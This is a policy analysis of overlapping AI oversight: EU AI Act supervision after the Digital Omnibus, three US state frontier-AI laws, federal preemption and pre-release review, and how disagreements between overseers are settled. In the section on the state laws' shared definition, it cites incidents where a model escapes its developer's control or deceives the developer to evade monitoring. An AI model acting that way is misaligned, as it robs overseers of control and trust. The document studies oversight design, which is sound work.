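In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks, including the models they use to measure risk. The AI Act gives supervision of banks' AI to national financial authorities. A large bank may therefore answer to the ECB for the soundness of its credit model and to a national authority for the same model's compliance with the AI Act, even though both are financial supervisors.

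The ECB and a national authority could make conflicting demands of a bank. Suppose the bank's model predicts defaults more accurately when it uses applicants' postcodes, but doing so puts an ethnic minority at a disadvantage. The national authority might object to the use of postcodes, while the ECB might object to a less accurate model. Under Article 74(7), national authorities should pass information of interest to the ECB without delay. Article 74 places no matching duty on the ECB and doesn't specify who decides if the two disagree. The bank could challenge the orders, but it would have to take the national authority to a national court and the ECB to the EU's courts.

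*Europe's new AI Act threatens supervisory 'chaos' for banks*, an article published soon after lawmakers agreed the Act, reported fears of a "supervisory turf war". One policy-maker warned that the Commission's new role could collide with the ECB's oversight of models. The Omnibus has since removed part of the reason for this fear. When a bank provides its own AI system for financial services, the national financial supervisor stays in charge even if the bank also built the underlying model. But the Commission's AI Office still becomes involved when an AI developer sells the bank a finished scoring system. The high-risk rules don't yet apply, so the warning has not been tested.

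### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57 in favour on 16 June 2026, with 174 abstentions. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules for uses such as credit scoring would have begun to apply. The main reasons its preamble gives for the delay are that the technical standards weren't ready and that many countries had been slow to set up their authorities.

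| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market by August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The delay also has a lasting effect, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply doesn't have to meet them unless its design later changes significantly. A bank could launch a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and use it unchanged for years without having to meet the high-risk rules. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

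The Omnibus also changed how supervision is divided between national authorities and the AI Office. The original Article 75 gave the Office powers to supervise a system if the same provider had developed both the system and its general-purpose model. The European Union (2024) explained in recital 161, part of the Act's preamble, that the aim was "to avoid overlapping competences". The new text makes the Office *exclusively* competent and extends its role to systems whose model comes from another company in the same group, and to AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine.

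National authorities continue to supervise AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, even if one company built both the model and the system. They also supervise certain systems that banks, police forces and border authorities provide. Deployers remain under national supervision unless they belong to the same group as the provider.

A national authority that suspects a provider under the AI Office's supervision can now only ask the Office to act. The Office has four months to agree or to explain in writing why it won't. This is better than allowing the Office to ignore the request, but an authority that disagrees with the explanation has no power under the Act to step in against the provider on its own.

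Normally a provider reports a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened. Providers supervised by the AI Office will instead report to the Office, which must pass the information on to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a developer based in Dublin sells an AI system that harms people in Portugal, the new rule requires the Office to tell Ireland but doesn't expressly require it to tell Portugal, whose authority is best placed to find other victims.

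Fundamental rights bodies now also depend more on market surveillance authorities. Under the amended Article 77, an equality authority requests documents about an AI system from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the company if necessary. Companies benefit from having one place to send documents, but a slow or uninterested market surveillance authority can delay a discrimination case. Equality authorities keep any power that other laws give them to question companies directly.

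### Which countries have named authorities

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. One authority in each country serves as the *single point of contact*, dealing with the public, the European Commission and other countries on behalf of all the national authorities. The April 2026 version of the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists a single point of contact for only eight of the 27 countries, and three of those eight appointments were still awaiting final adoption. By 17 June 2026, according to the tracking site artificialintelligenceact.eu, nine countries had named both a market surveillance authority and the authority that approves notified bodies. Another twelve had done so only in part, and six had named neither.

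The eight contact points are very different bodies. Italy chose its cybersecurity agency, Latvia its consumer protection centre and Luxembourg its data protection commission. Lithuania, Cyprus and Slovenia chose communications regulators, and Spain chose a dedicated AI agency. This variety may help the authorities as a group notice different dangers, but it may also lead them to interpret the same rule differently, since a cybersecurity agency and a consumer authority are likely to have different concerns.

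Ireland has gone furthest in dividing supervision among authorities. In September 2025 its government announced that it had designated some 15 of them (Euronews, 2025). Under this model, regulators who already know each sector supervise AI, but there are many more boundaries between authorities, and each authority needs staff who understand AI. Ireland's choice of the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment as its point of contact is also open to objection, because the Commission says that market surveillance authorities should be independent and impartial, and an enterprise minister is also responsible for promoting business.

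Germany has taken a more centralised approach. Its implementing law took effect on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the deadline, and gave a central role to the federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, according to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026). In *KI-MIG*, TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing companies, welcomed the decision to concentrate market surveillance there but called for the regulator to build up its capacity quickly. Denmark had still not appointed its national supervisor in early August, so people there had no route for complaints, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reports.

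Once member states have named their authorities, those authorities still have to work together. In March 2026, member states described difficulties in achieving this across sectors and borders. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge*, reports that national systems differed in structure, approach and capacity, which created a risk of inconsistent enforcement. Officials hoped that the single points of contact and stronger coordination at EU level would help, but expected no quick solution. A point of contact can forward a complaint to the right office, but neither it nor the AI Board can make two authorities agree.

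### How much power should the AI Office have?

A few companies develop the leading general-purpose models and sell them throughout the EU. If 27 countries each examined the same model, they would duplicate work and compete for the same few specialists. The AI Office can examine a model once and apply what it learns to systems the developer builds on that model. It may also be less tempted than national authorities to protect a local employer, a temptation that seems to have made American state bank supervisors more lenient. In the running example, an attack could cross borders faster than national authorities could consult one another.

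Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For the systems it supervises, the Office can inspect a company's premises, order the company to provide access and impose daily penalties until it obeys. When one of these systems needs outside assessment before sale, the Commission assigns the work to a notified body, so the provider pays but can't pick the most lenient assessor. Other providers can usually choose their own notified body.

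Capacity is the most immediate objection. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Omnibus requires the Office to have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's budget process. By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). But it had begun to question companies by November, when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The detailed procedure for cases against AI systems was still a draft that month. Outsiders could comment on it, as the Future of Life Institute did in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

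A second objection is that exclusive power removes the other authorities' chance to catch what the AI Office misses, and more staff at the Office would not restore that chance. Suppose an AI developer sells a faulty system in ten countries, and each national authority has a 20% chance of discovering the fault within a year. If they work independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one discovers it, so the AI Office would have to find 89% of such faults to do as well alone. Even if the national authorities relied on one another and each one's chance fell to 10%, together they would find 65%. The real figures would be lower if they all worked from the developer's own documents, and countries without an authority would find nothing.

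Putting all the power in one institution doesn't guarantee that its parts will share what they know. The Commission also enforces the EU's rules for large online platforms, and coordination was one reason for putting the AI Office in charge of the AI inside those platforms. But according to the Omnibus's preamble, officials may use information from one set of proceedings in the other only if the company agrees. This protects companies from investigators who gather evidence under one law to use it under another, but it also lets a company stop two teams in the same institution from combining their evidence.

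The case for a central expert body is strong, but other bodies could still have the power to act. The Act could give the AI Office four months to act first, then let a national authority proceed if the Office had declined to act without a good reason, much as American air quality law lets the federal agency step in for a state. That would bring back some duplication and risk of conflicting decisions, but relying on a 36-person unit with no backup is riskier, at least until the Office has shown how many faults it can find.

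## State and federal oversight of AI in the United States

The United States has no general AI law like the European Union's. California, New York and Illinois regulate the companies that develop the most capable models. The federal government reviews some of those models before release, using a framework it has not published. It has also tried to displace state AI laws, so the two levels of government disagree about both who should oversee AI and how.

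### Three state laws

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and New York followed with the RAISE Act in December. The two laws differed widely at first, but New York amended its law in March 2026 to align it with California's, as IAPP's *The New Frontier* explains. Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026.

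*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, finds that all three focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

SB 53 covers *frontier models*, general-purpose models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must:

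- publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow it;
- publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played;
- send the state a summary of the risks from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger;
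- give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not punish them for reporting serious dangers to the authorities.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the scope of New York's amended law as largely identical to that of SB 53. The three laws differ mainly in their deadlines, audits and penalties.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
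| Usual deadline for reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Who can sue over violations | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

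In December 2026, only California's law is in force. None of the three state laws requires the state's approval before a release. A state can sue a company for breaking its own safety framework, but it can't order the company to adopt a stricter one. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois approach to securities law, which makes companies disclose risks and leaves investors to judge them.

The Illinois audit adds a layer that checks another layer. An engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, printed before the bill became law, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer can't make payment depend on the result, and it must show the auditor unredacted documents. But the developer still chooses the auditor, who may want next year's contract, much as American bank supervisors once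 wanted to keep the banks that paid their fees. The audit tests whether the developer has complied with the law, so a developer that follows a weak safety framework could pass.

The engrossed version of the bill gives the state less access than it gives the auditor. The attorney general can ask for the audit report, but the developer may first remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. State officials may then have to trust the auditor about what was removed, as the public has to trust METR about Anthropic.

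### A definition that all three share

The three laws use nearly identical definitions, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. This makes them easier to obey, but a mistake in a shared definition can weaken all three at once.

Suppose a criminal uses the company's model to break into a hospital, and three patients die. Under the California statute and the Illinois bill, a critical safety incident has to fit one of four descriptions:

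- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's internal parameters, and this leads to death or injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe much more likely.
- Harm results from a catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk means a risk that certain kinds of events will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If the criminal directed the attack step by step, the company would probably have no duty to report it to either state, no matter how many patients died.

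This resembles the earlier case in which engineers copied a safety team's faulty list into the monitor. Even one state with a broader definition would close the gap, at least for companies subject to its law, but more states with the same definition would not.

### Which duties conflict?

The state duties mostly repeat one another, so under the GAO's distinction they overlap rather than conflict. A company that reports an incident to all three states within 72 hours meets every usual deadline. It can also write one safety framework for all three. The Illinois audit adds work but doesn't contradict California's or New York's requirements.

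The three states could still conflict in practice. One attorney general might accept a vague description of how a company protects its models, while another sues over the same words. The company could usually satisfy both by writing a more detailed description, unless the detail would help an attacker. It could not be sure it had complied until all three states agreed on how much to publish.

Federal secrecy is more likely to cause a true conflict, because a federal agency might forbid a company to disclose an incident that California requires it to report. SB 53 avoids most such conflicts because it doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal body. The contract exception is potentially broad, since a federal agency might be able to suspend one company's duty to report under state law by putting a confidentiality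 clause in a contract.

### What an executive order can do

*Preemption* occurs when a higher government's law displaces a lower government's. The US Constitution makes valid federal law superior to state law. Congress can preempt state rules expressly by writing a ban on them into a statute. Courts can also find *implied* preemption, either because federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for state rules or because a state rule conflicts with a federal one. A conflict exists if nobody can obey both rules, or if the state rule obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

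An executive order is the president's instruction to federal officials. The law firm Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* explains that an order can't preempt state law by itself. An order can direct officials to use powers they already have, such as the power to sue a state.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, five months after the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the order required the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to fight the states' AI laws in court. The order also barred states from some federal broadband money if their AI laws were "onerous". The Commerce Department was to list problematic state laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*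 (2026), an Associated Press report. The White House said it would not target laws against fraud or laws that protect consumers and children.

With no federal AI statute to rely on, the task force has to use broader constitutional arguments. Manatt expected three:

- *Free speech:* a model's output is a form of expression, and state rules unlawfully control it. The states would reply that they regulate conduct and affect speech only incidentally.
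- *Interstate commerce:* nobody can develop a model for one state only, so a state's rules burden the whole country. The states would reply that courts often uphold safety and consumer laws whose effects elsewhere are a by-product.
- *National security:* rules that apply above a certain amount of computing power single out large American developers and intrude on federal policy. This argument would be stronger if a federal statute set a different threshold.

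Manatt considers none of these arguments frivolous or settled, and expects the courts to take years to resolve them. It also doubts that the threat to withhold broadband money is legal. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not threaten states' existing Medicaid funds to make them expand the programme. But a court might find the broadband threat less coercive, because Medicaid is a very large part of state budgets and the threat covers only money left over after states have paid for building networks.

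The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, offered another theory of preemption in July 2026. Its proposed policy statement treats a law like Colorado's 2024 AI Act as impliedly preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The executive order had suggested that such a conflict might arise if a state made a company alter a model's truthful answers to avoid discrimination, because the altered answers might then break the federal ban on deceiving consumers. That would be a true conflict if the state law required false answers, but a duty to test a hiring tool for bias, or to tell applicants that a company uses one, does not require them. The commission asked for comments, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

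### Colorado retreats before a ruling

Colorado's 2024 act required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems in important decisions such as hiring. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it, according to Broadband Breakfast, but Colorado rewrote the act before any court ruled. The replacement, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version dropped important requirements for safety and testing.

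This is hard to reconcile with an Associated Press report a month later that the White House had given no indication of having gone to court against a state's AI law. Either way, no court has endorsed the federal theory, and the case set no precedent for other states.

Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, credits the executive order with rolling back or narrowing laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas. The order may have contributed in Colorado, but legislators there had already postponed the act, and Polis had doubts about it when he signed it in 2024. Texas is a weaker example because it passed a narrowed AI law in June 2025, six months before the order. Dunne also notes that the order did not stop the laws on frontier models. Illinois passed its law almost unanimously after the order, and legislators across the country introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025.

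### A ceiling or a floor

Congress could settle the question with a statute. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Members of both parties criticised it.

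In July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It would set national requirements for risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States could keep their general laws, rules for people and companies that use AI, protections for children and conditions on their own purchases.

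That version is a *ceiling* because states could not require more than the federal law does in those areas. In November Trahan proposed a *floor* instead, which would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal act and override weaker ones. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and the bill is being rewritten along these lines.

A federal floor, which lets states set more protective rules, can be hard to apply. Suppose the federal law required a report within 72 hours of any death, and a state required one within 24 hours but only when ten people had died. The state law would require faster reports but cover fewer cases. Unless Congress said how to compare them, a company might not know which law was more protective until a court decided.

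### Federal review before release

While Congress debated, the executive branch added its own layer of oversight. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities. On 2 June the president signed an order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release.

Section 3(c) of the order says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the section still lays the groundwork for licensing by creating a government benchmark that could measure when a model has become dangerous. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that courts would quickly block any mandatory licensing system not authorised by statute.

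The administration could stop a release through export controls, without the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied them to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, though the Brennan Center (2026) describes the result as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Under American export rules, giving a foreigner access inside the United States can count as an export, so a company that can't tell which customers are foreign may have to block them all. Access returned on 1 July.

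During those 19 days, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In early July the administration approved a wider launch. It reportedly finished the voluntary framework in August but declined to publish it.

Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), written for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, that these steps together amount to licensing. He reasons that after Anthropic's experience no developer could treat a federal request as optional. He uses the same description in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, where he asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

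Some people who usually disagree with Conner's think tank have also criticised the policy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the programme an involuntary preapproval system in June. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, calling it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" and blaming a failure to hire experts in advance.

The evidence for coercion is strong in Anthropic's case but indirect in OpenAI's, since OpenAI might have agreed to a limited release anyway. The term "licensing" may also make the federal system sound more predictable than it is. A company that meets the published conditions of an ordinary licence knows it can go ahead, but the federal system gives companies no such assurance.

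### When one decision overrides the rest

Conner accepts that the June shutdown may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but calls this case arbitrary and suggests it may have been retaliation. The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months over military uses of its models. Without seeing the evidence, outsiders can't rule out either safety concerns or retaliation as the motive.

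A federal reviewer with the power to stop any release lets fewer unsafe AI systems through, as long as the other overseers keep doing their own reviews. But they may treat federal approval as final. If a company releases everything the federal reviewer approves, its own safety team no longer catches what the reviewer misses.

No state can restore access to a model that the Commerce Department wrongly blocks. If the federal reviewer wrongly approves a model, the three state laws let officials read the company's reports and sue over violations, but not stop the release. The federal executive is therefore the only public body that has shown it can hold back a frontier model, which makes it a possible single point of failure.

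Courts offer only a limited check on export-control decisions. Congress exempted most of these decisions from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies, although a company can still bring constitutional claims. Even a successful case could take longer than the 19 days that Anthropic's models were unavailable.

Secrecy makes abuse harder for outsiders to detect. Conner describes hypothetical cases in which an administration gives one political party early access to a powerful model, or delays one company's product to help a competitor. Conner proposes that Congress grant a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. The federal government could still block a model quickly, but other institutions would have a chance to correct its decision.

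### One national rule or several layers

Supporters of a single national rule argue that because a developer releases much the same model everywhere, the strictest state can set the rules for people in the other 49, who cannot vote in that state. The White House also argues that many different state rules could slow American companies in their competition with China.

Separate state rules place a modest burden on companies today because the duties are so similar, but that burden could grow quickly. If twenty states each required a different auditor to inspect a company's unredacted files, the company would have to answer twenty sets of questions and protect its secrets in twenty more places.

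National security is the best reason for a strong federal role. Federal agencies have classified information about foreign hackers and weapons programmes, and staff who can legally use it. A state emergency office is unlikely to know whether a model's advice on making a pathogen would work. In the running example, the federal government might also know that a hostile country was already planning to attack hospitals.

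These are good reasons to have a federal layer, but they don't show that states should have no layer of their own. State duties can serve as a backstop if a federal regulator is absent, short of staff or too close to the industry. So far they are the only binding duties of this kind, because Congress has passed no frontier AI law. The administration that controls the federal review has also tried to remove state AI laws. If it succeeded and its own review was poor, both layers would fail because of the same administration.

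State oversight also has weaknesses. State officials depend largely on what developers tell them, so a developer could deceive both state and federal officials with one misleading report. States may also protect a valuable local industry, as state bank supervisors seem to have protected local economies. California is home to OpenAI and Anthropic, and its governor vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in 2024.

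States can also experiment with different rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's review of laws up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that follow existing industry practice became law. The three statutes are nearly identical, so they test few different approaches. The main exception is the Illinois audit, but a federal ceiling that took effect before 2028 could end it before anyone learnt whether it worked. Colorado's attempt to prevent discrimination has already ended without anyone learning whether it worked.

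On balance, a national floor is the better choice for now. Duplicate reports cost little, and nobody has yet shown how well the federal review works. The argument for a ceiling would be stronger if many states demanded separate audits or imposed duties that no company could meet at the same time.

### Accepting a federal standard as equivalent

All three state laws already contain a way to reduce duplication without giving up state enforcement. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes how these clauses work:

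1. A state agency identifies a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is substantially equivalent to the state's requirements, or stricter.
2. A developer declares that it will follow the federal standard instead.
3. As long as it does so, the state treats it as complying with the matching state duties.
4. If it breaks the federal standard, it breaks state law too.

The last step keeps California as a second enforcer. If a federal agency requires incident reports but never punishes companies for failing to send them, California's attorney general could still sue a company that chose to follow the federal rule and then didn't report. Even voluntary federal guidance could become binding in this way, though only for companies that opted in.

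California and New York accept a federal standard in place of their own only for incident reporting. Illinois would also accept one for safety frameworks and audits, but the engrossed version of its bill would require that standard to include independent audits at least as strict as the state's. A federal rule that covers only incident reports could therefore satisfy California but not Illinois.

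State officials decide which federal standards count as equivalent. California's emergency office may recognise a federal standard but doesn't have to, and it must withdraw recognition if the standard no longer qualifies. This protects the state if a federal agency later weakens its rules. But a company can't be sure that three states will judge the same federal rule the same way, so some duplication could remain.

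The clauses may also help state laws survive in court. Morrison Foerster argues that a state that accepts an equivalent federal rule is less likely to obstruct a future federal law, so judges have less reason to find implied preemption. The clauses would not protect state rules that Congress expressly bans.

No federal standard is known to have qualified yet. In September 2026, Morrison Foerster still described qualifying standards as yet to come. The framework that followed the June order is a poor candidate because it mainly covers access before release rather than incident reports. The administration has also kept it secret, so states can't openly compare it with their own laws. The FRONTIER Act covers both incident reports and audits, so it could qualify in all three states if Congress passed it as a floor. If Congress passed it as a ceiling, it might displace the state duties and leave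 the clauses without effect.

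## Settling disagreement, and the problem of the final arbiter

Overseers who judge separately will sometimes disagree, for example about whether a company should release a model. An *arbiter* is the person, body or rule that settles such disagreements. Relying on an arbiter may bring back the single point of failure that having several overseers was meant to remove.

### The dilemma

Suppose the safety team clears the model, but the outside evaluator reports that it can break into a hospital's network. The problem has four steps.

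1. Overseers who can disagree need some way to settle what happens next.
2. Whatever settles it can fail.
3. If that failure is enough to let the danger through, the system has a single point of failure again.
4. Another overseer could check the arbiter, but those two may disagree as well, so the problem repeats without end.

Aircraft designers face the same problem. Downer describes an electronic supervisor that responds to engine failure on an airliner by cutting the fuel and adjusting the rudder to balance the thrust. The supervisor can fail too. Giving every such device a backup wouldn't solve this, because something would then have to choose between the device and its backup. According to a 1993 report to the FAA that Downer quotes, some of these mechanisms are single points of failure and "just have to work correctly".

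The third step is a matter of degree. Suppose two independent overseers each miss 10% of dangerous models and wrongly object to 10% of safe ones. They will disagree about 18% of the models of each kind. If an arbiter decides only those cases, and decides wrongly with probability a, the share of dangerous models that get through is

0.01 + 0.18a

The same formula gives the share of safe models blocked.

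| How disagreements end | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Any objection stops the release | 1% | 19% |
| An arbiter decides and is wrong 10% of the time | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| An arbiter decides and is wrong 30% of the time | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| An arbiter tosses a coin | 10% | 10% |
| An arbiter always allows the release | 19% | 1% |

If the arbiter settles disagreements by tossing a coin, two overseers do no better than one. An arbiter who always sides with release, perhaps because the company's sales depend on it, lets through nearly twice as many dangerous models as a single overseer would, but still can't release a model that both overseers reject. An arbiter who can overrule the overseers when they agree is a much more serious single point of failure.

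### Kegworth

On 8 January 1989 a British Midland Boeing 737-400 left London for Belfast with 126 people on board. The plane had two engines and could fly on one. According to *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990), part of a fan blade broke off in the left engine at 28,300 feet. The pilots felt heavy vibration and smelled burning. When the captain asked which engine was causing the trouble, the first officer began to say the left, then said the right.

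The pilots throttled back the undamaged right engine and the shuddering stopped, but only because they had just disconnected the automatic throttle, which allowed the damaged left engine to settle. They took the calm as proof that they had chosen correctly and shut the right engine down. The left engine lost power 2.4 nautical miles from the runway, and the pilots couldn't restart the right one in time. The aircraft crashed beside a motorway near the village of Kegworth, killing 47 people.

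Trimble found that the warning system was wired correctly, although Downer blames miswiring. The instruments had pointed to the left engine, whose vibration gauge stayed at its maximum for several minutes. Many pilots had come to disregard such gauges because older ones were unreliable.

The second engine gave no protection once the pilots had chosen wrongly between the two. The FAA's *Boeing 737-400* points out that the broken blade should not have led to a catastrophe, since it didn't threaten the aircraft's structure or the pilots' ability to control it.

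Leaving the choice to a pilot can also make an aircraft look safer on paper. According to Downer, the FAA assesses the reliability of crews separately from that of aircraft. A manufacturer can therefore escape the regress in its calculations by making the pilot the arbiter, whether or not this makes flying safer. An AI company could similarly state that a senior manager will settle any dispute about a release, without ever testing how well its managers settle disputes.

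### A simpler arbiter

One reply to the dilemma is that the arbiter can be simpler than the things it judges, and so easier to test and less likely to fail. Engineers rely on this hope, but Downer warns that the devices that manage backups tend to become complicated themselves. It can be hard to tell which of two disagreeing parts is faulty.

The reply works better for some disputes than for others. If the evaluator says the model can break into a hospital's network, the evaluator can repeat the attack on a copy of such a network while the arbiter watches. The arbiter needs to know only whether the attack succeeded, not how to design it. No demonstration can prove the safety team's opposite claim, that the model can't do this by any method. A simple arbiter could therefore hold the model back whenever the evaluator can reproduce a serious attack.

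Many disputes have no such test. The safety team may accept that the attack works but argue that real hospitals would notice it, or that other models already make it possible. An arbiter would then need almost as much expertise as the overseers, and might share their mistakes.

### Guards in a circle

The regress assumes that every overseer needs a new one above it. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Hurwicz (2007) offered an alternative with three guards and a treasure. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Guard 1 also watches guard 3, so every guard is watched without the need for a fourth.

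Hurwicz added the condition that watching must keep the guards honest. Suppose guard 1 steals the treasure and guard 2 says nothing. Guard 3 should then report guard 2. If guard 3 also says nothing, the only person left to object is guard 1, the thief. The theft succeeds if all three guards agree to share the proceeds. If they split a $90,000 treasure equally, a reward of more than $30,000 for reporting would give any of them a reason to break the agreement.

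Hurwicz also thought that a chain of guards could end without forming a circle. Some people, whom he called *intervenors*, obey the rules because of their own ethics and have enough power or standing to make others obey. Voters can remove officials who tolerate corruption. Ambition can help too. In one agency Hurwicz describes, staff took bribes and gave a share to their supervisors, who passed a share further up. Senior judicial officials ended this with a sting operation that also advanced their careers.

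These are good answers to dishonesty, but they help less with honest disagreement. If the safety team and the evaluator are both sincere but interpret the same test differently, a circle can confirm that each did the work and reported it truthfully, but somebody still has to choose between their conclusions. Voters are also better able to punish bribery than to judge a test of hacking skill.

### A rule in place of a judge

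The company could agree in advance not to release the model if any overseer objects, so that nobody has to decide who is right. As with the voting rules for reviewers, this rule gives the fewest misses and the most false blocks.

The rule moves some of the arbiter's power to whoever decides who counts as an overseer. A company, for example, could get rid of a troublesome objection by not renewing the evaluator's contract. Someone must also be able to lift a stop, or one mistaken evaluator could block a model forever. That person is again an arbiter, but has more time to decide because the model stays blocked in the meantime.

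Stopping also has to be the safe choice. If each pilot at Kegworth had suspected a different engine, a rule to shut down any suspect engine would have stopped both. For an unreleased model, waiting is usually safe. But if a hospital already uses the model to defend its network, a sudden shutdown could leave the network exposed. Returning to an earlier version might be a better default.

### Appeal and reversal

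A wrong decision does less damage if someone can reverse it in time. The Kegworth pilots had about 20 minutes between the first vibration and the crash. According to the FAA, they could still have restarted the right engine 13 nautical miles from the runway. About seven minutes into the emergency, the captain began to review what had happened, but radio messages interrupted him. Three cabin attendants had seen signs of fire from the left engine, and passengers were puzzled to hear the captain blame the right one, but nobody told the pilots.

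So even when a decision is reversible in principle, someone needs time to reconsider it, and people with contrary evidence need a way to reach that person.

Appeals can also turn right decisions into wrong ones. Suppose an arbiter is wrong 10% of the time, and an appeal body corrects 80% of these errors but also overturns 5% of the correct decisions. The final error rate is 6.5%. If the appeal body overturned more than about 9% of the correct decisions, it would introduce more errors than it corrected.

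Appeals don't remove the need for a check on the final arbiter, because even the highest court can be wrong. They do make its mistakes less dangerous, since new evidence can reopen a decision. This doesn't work for decisions that can't be undone. A company can release a blocked model later, but once it publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download, no court can recall the copies. There is therefore a good case for withholding a disputed model until the appeal is over.

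### Tools for coordination

An arbiter has fewer disputes to settle if authorities resolve their differences early. Freeman and Rossi set out a range of tools for this, from optional consultation to direction by the president. The table adds a lead authority, acceptance of equivalent rules, and standing forums. The drawbacks in the last column are mostly inferred from how each tool works, not measured.

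| Tool | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Optional consultation | An authority may ask another for advice | It can avoid asking when it expects unwelcome advice |
| Required consultation | It must ask, but may ignore the answer | Delay, with a risk that asking becomes a formality |
| Required public response | It must answer the advice in public | More staff time, and more material for lawsuits |
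| Default position | It must follow the advice unless it can justify not doing so | The adviser has influence without responsibility for the result |
| Required consent | It can't act unless the other authority agrees | Either authority can block urgent action |
| Agreement between agencies | They divide the work or promise to share information | Either may neglect the agreement, and the public may not know it exists |
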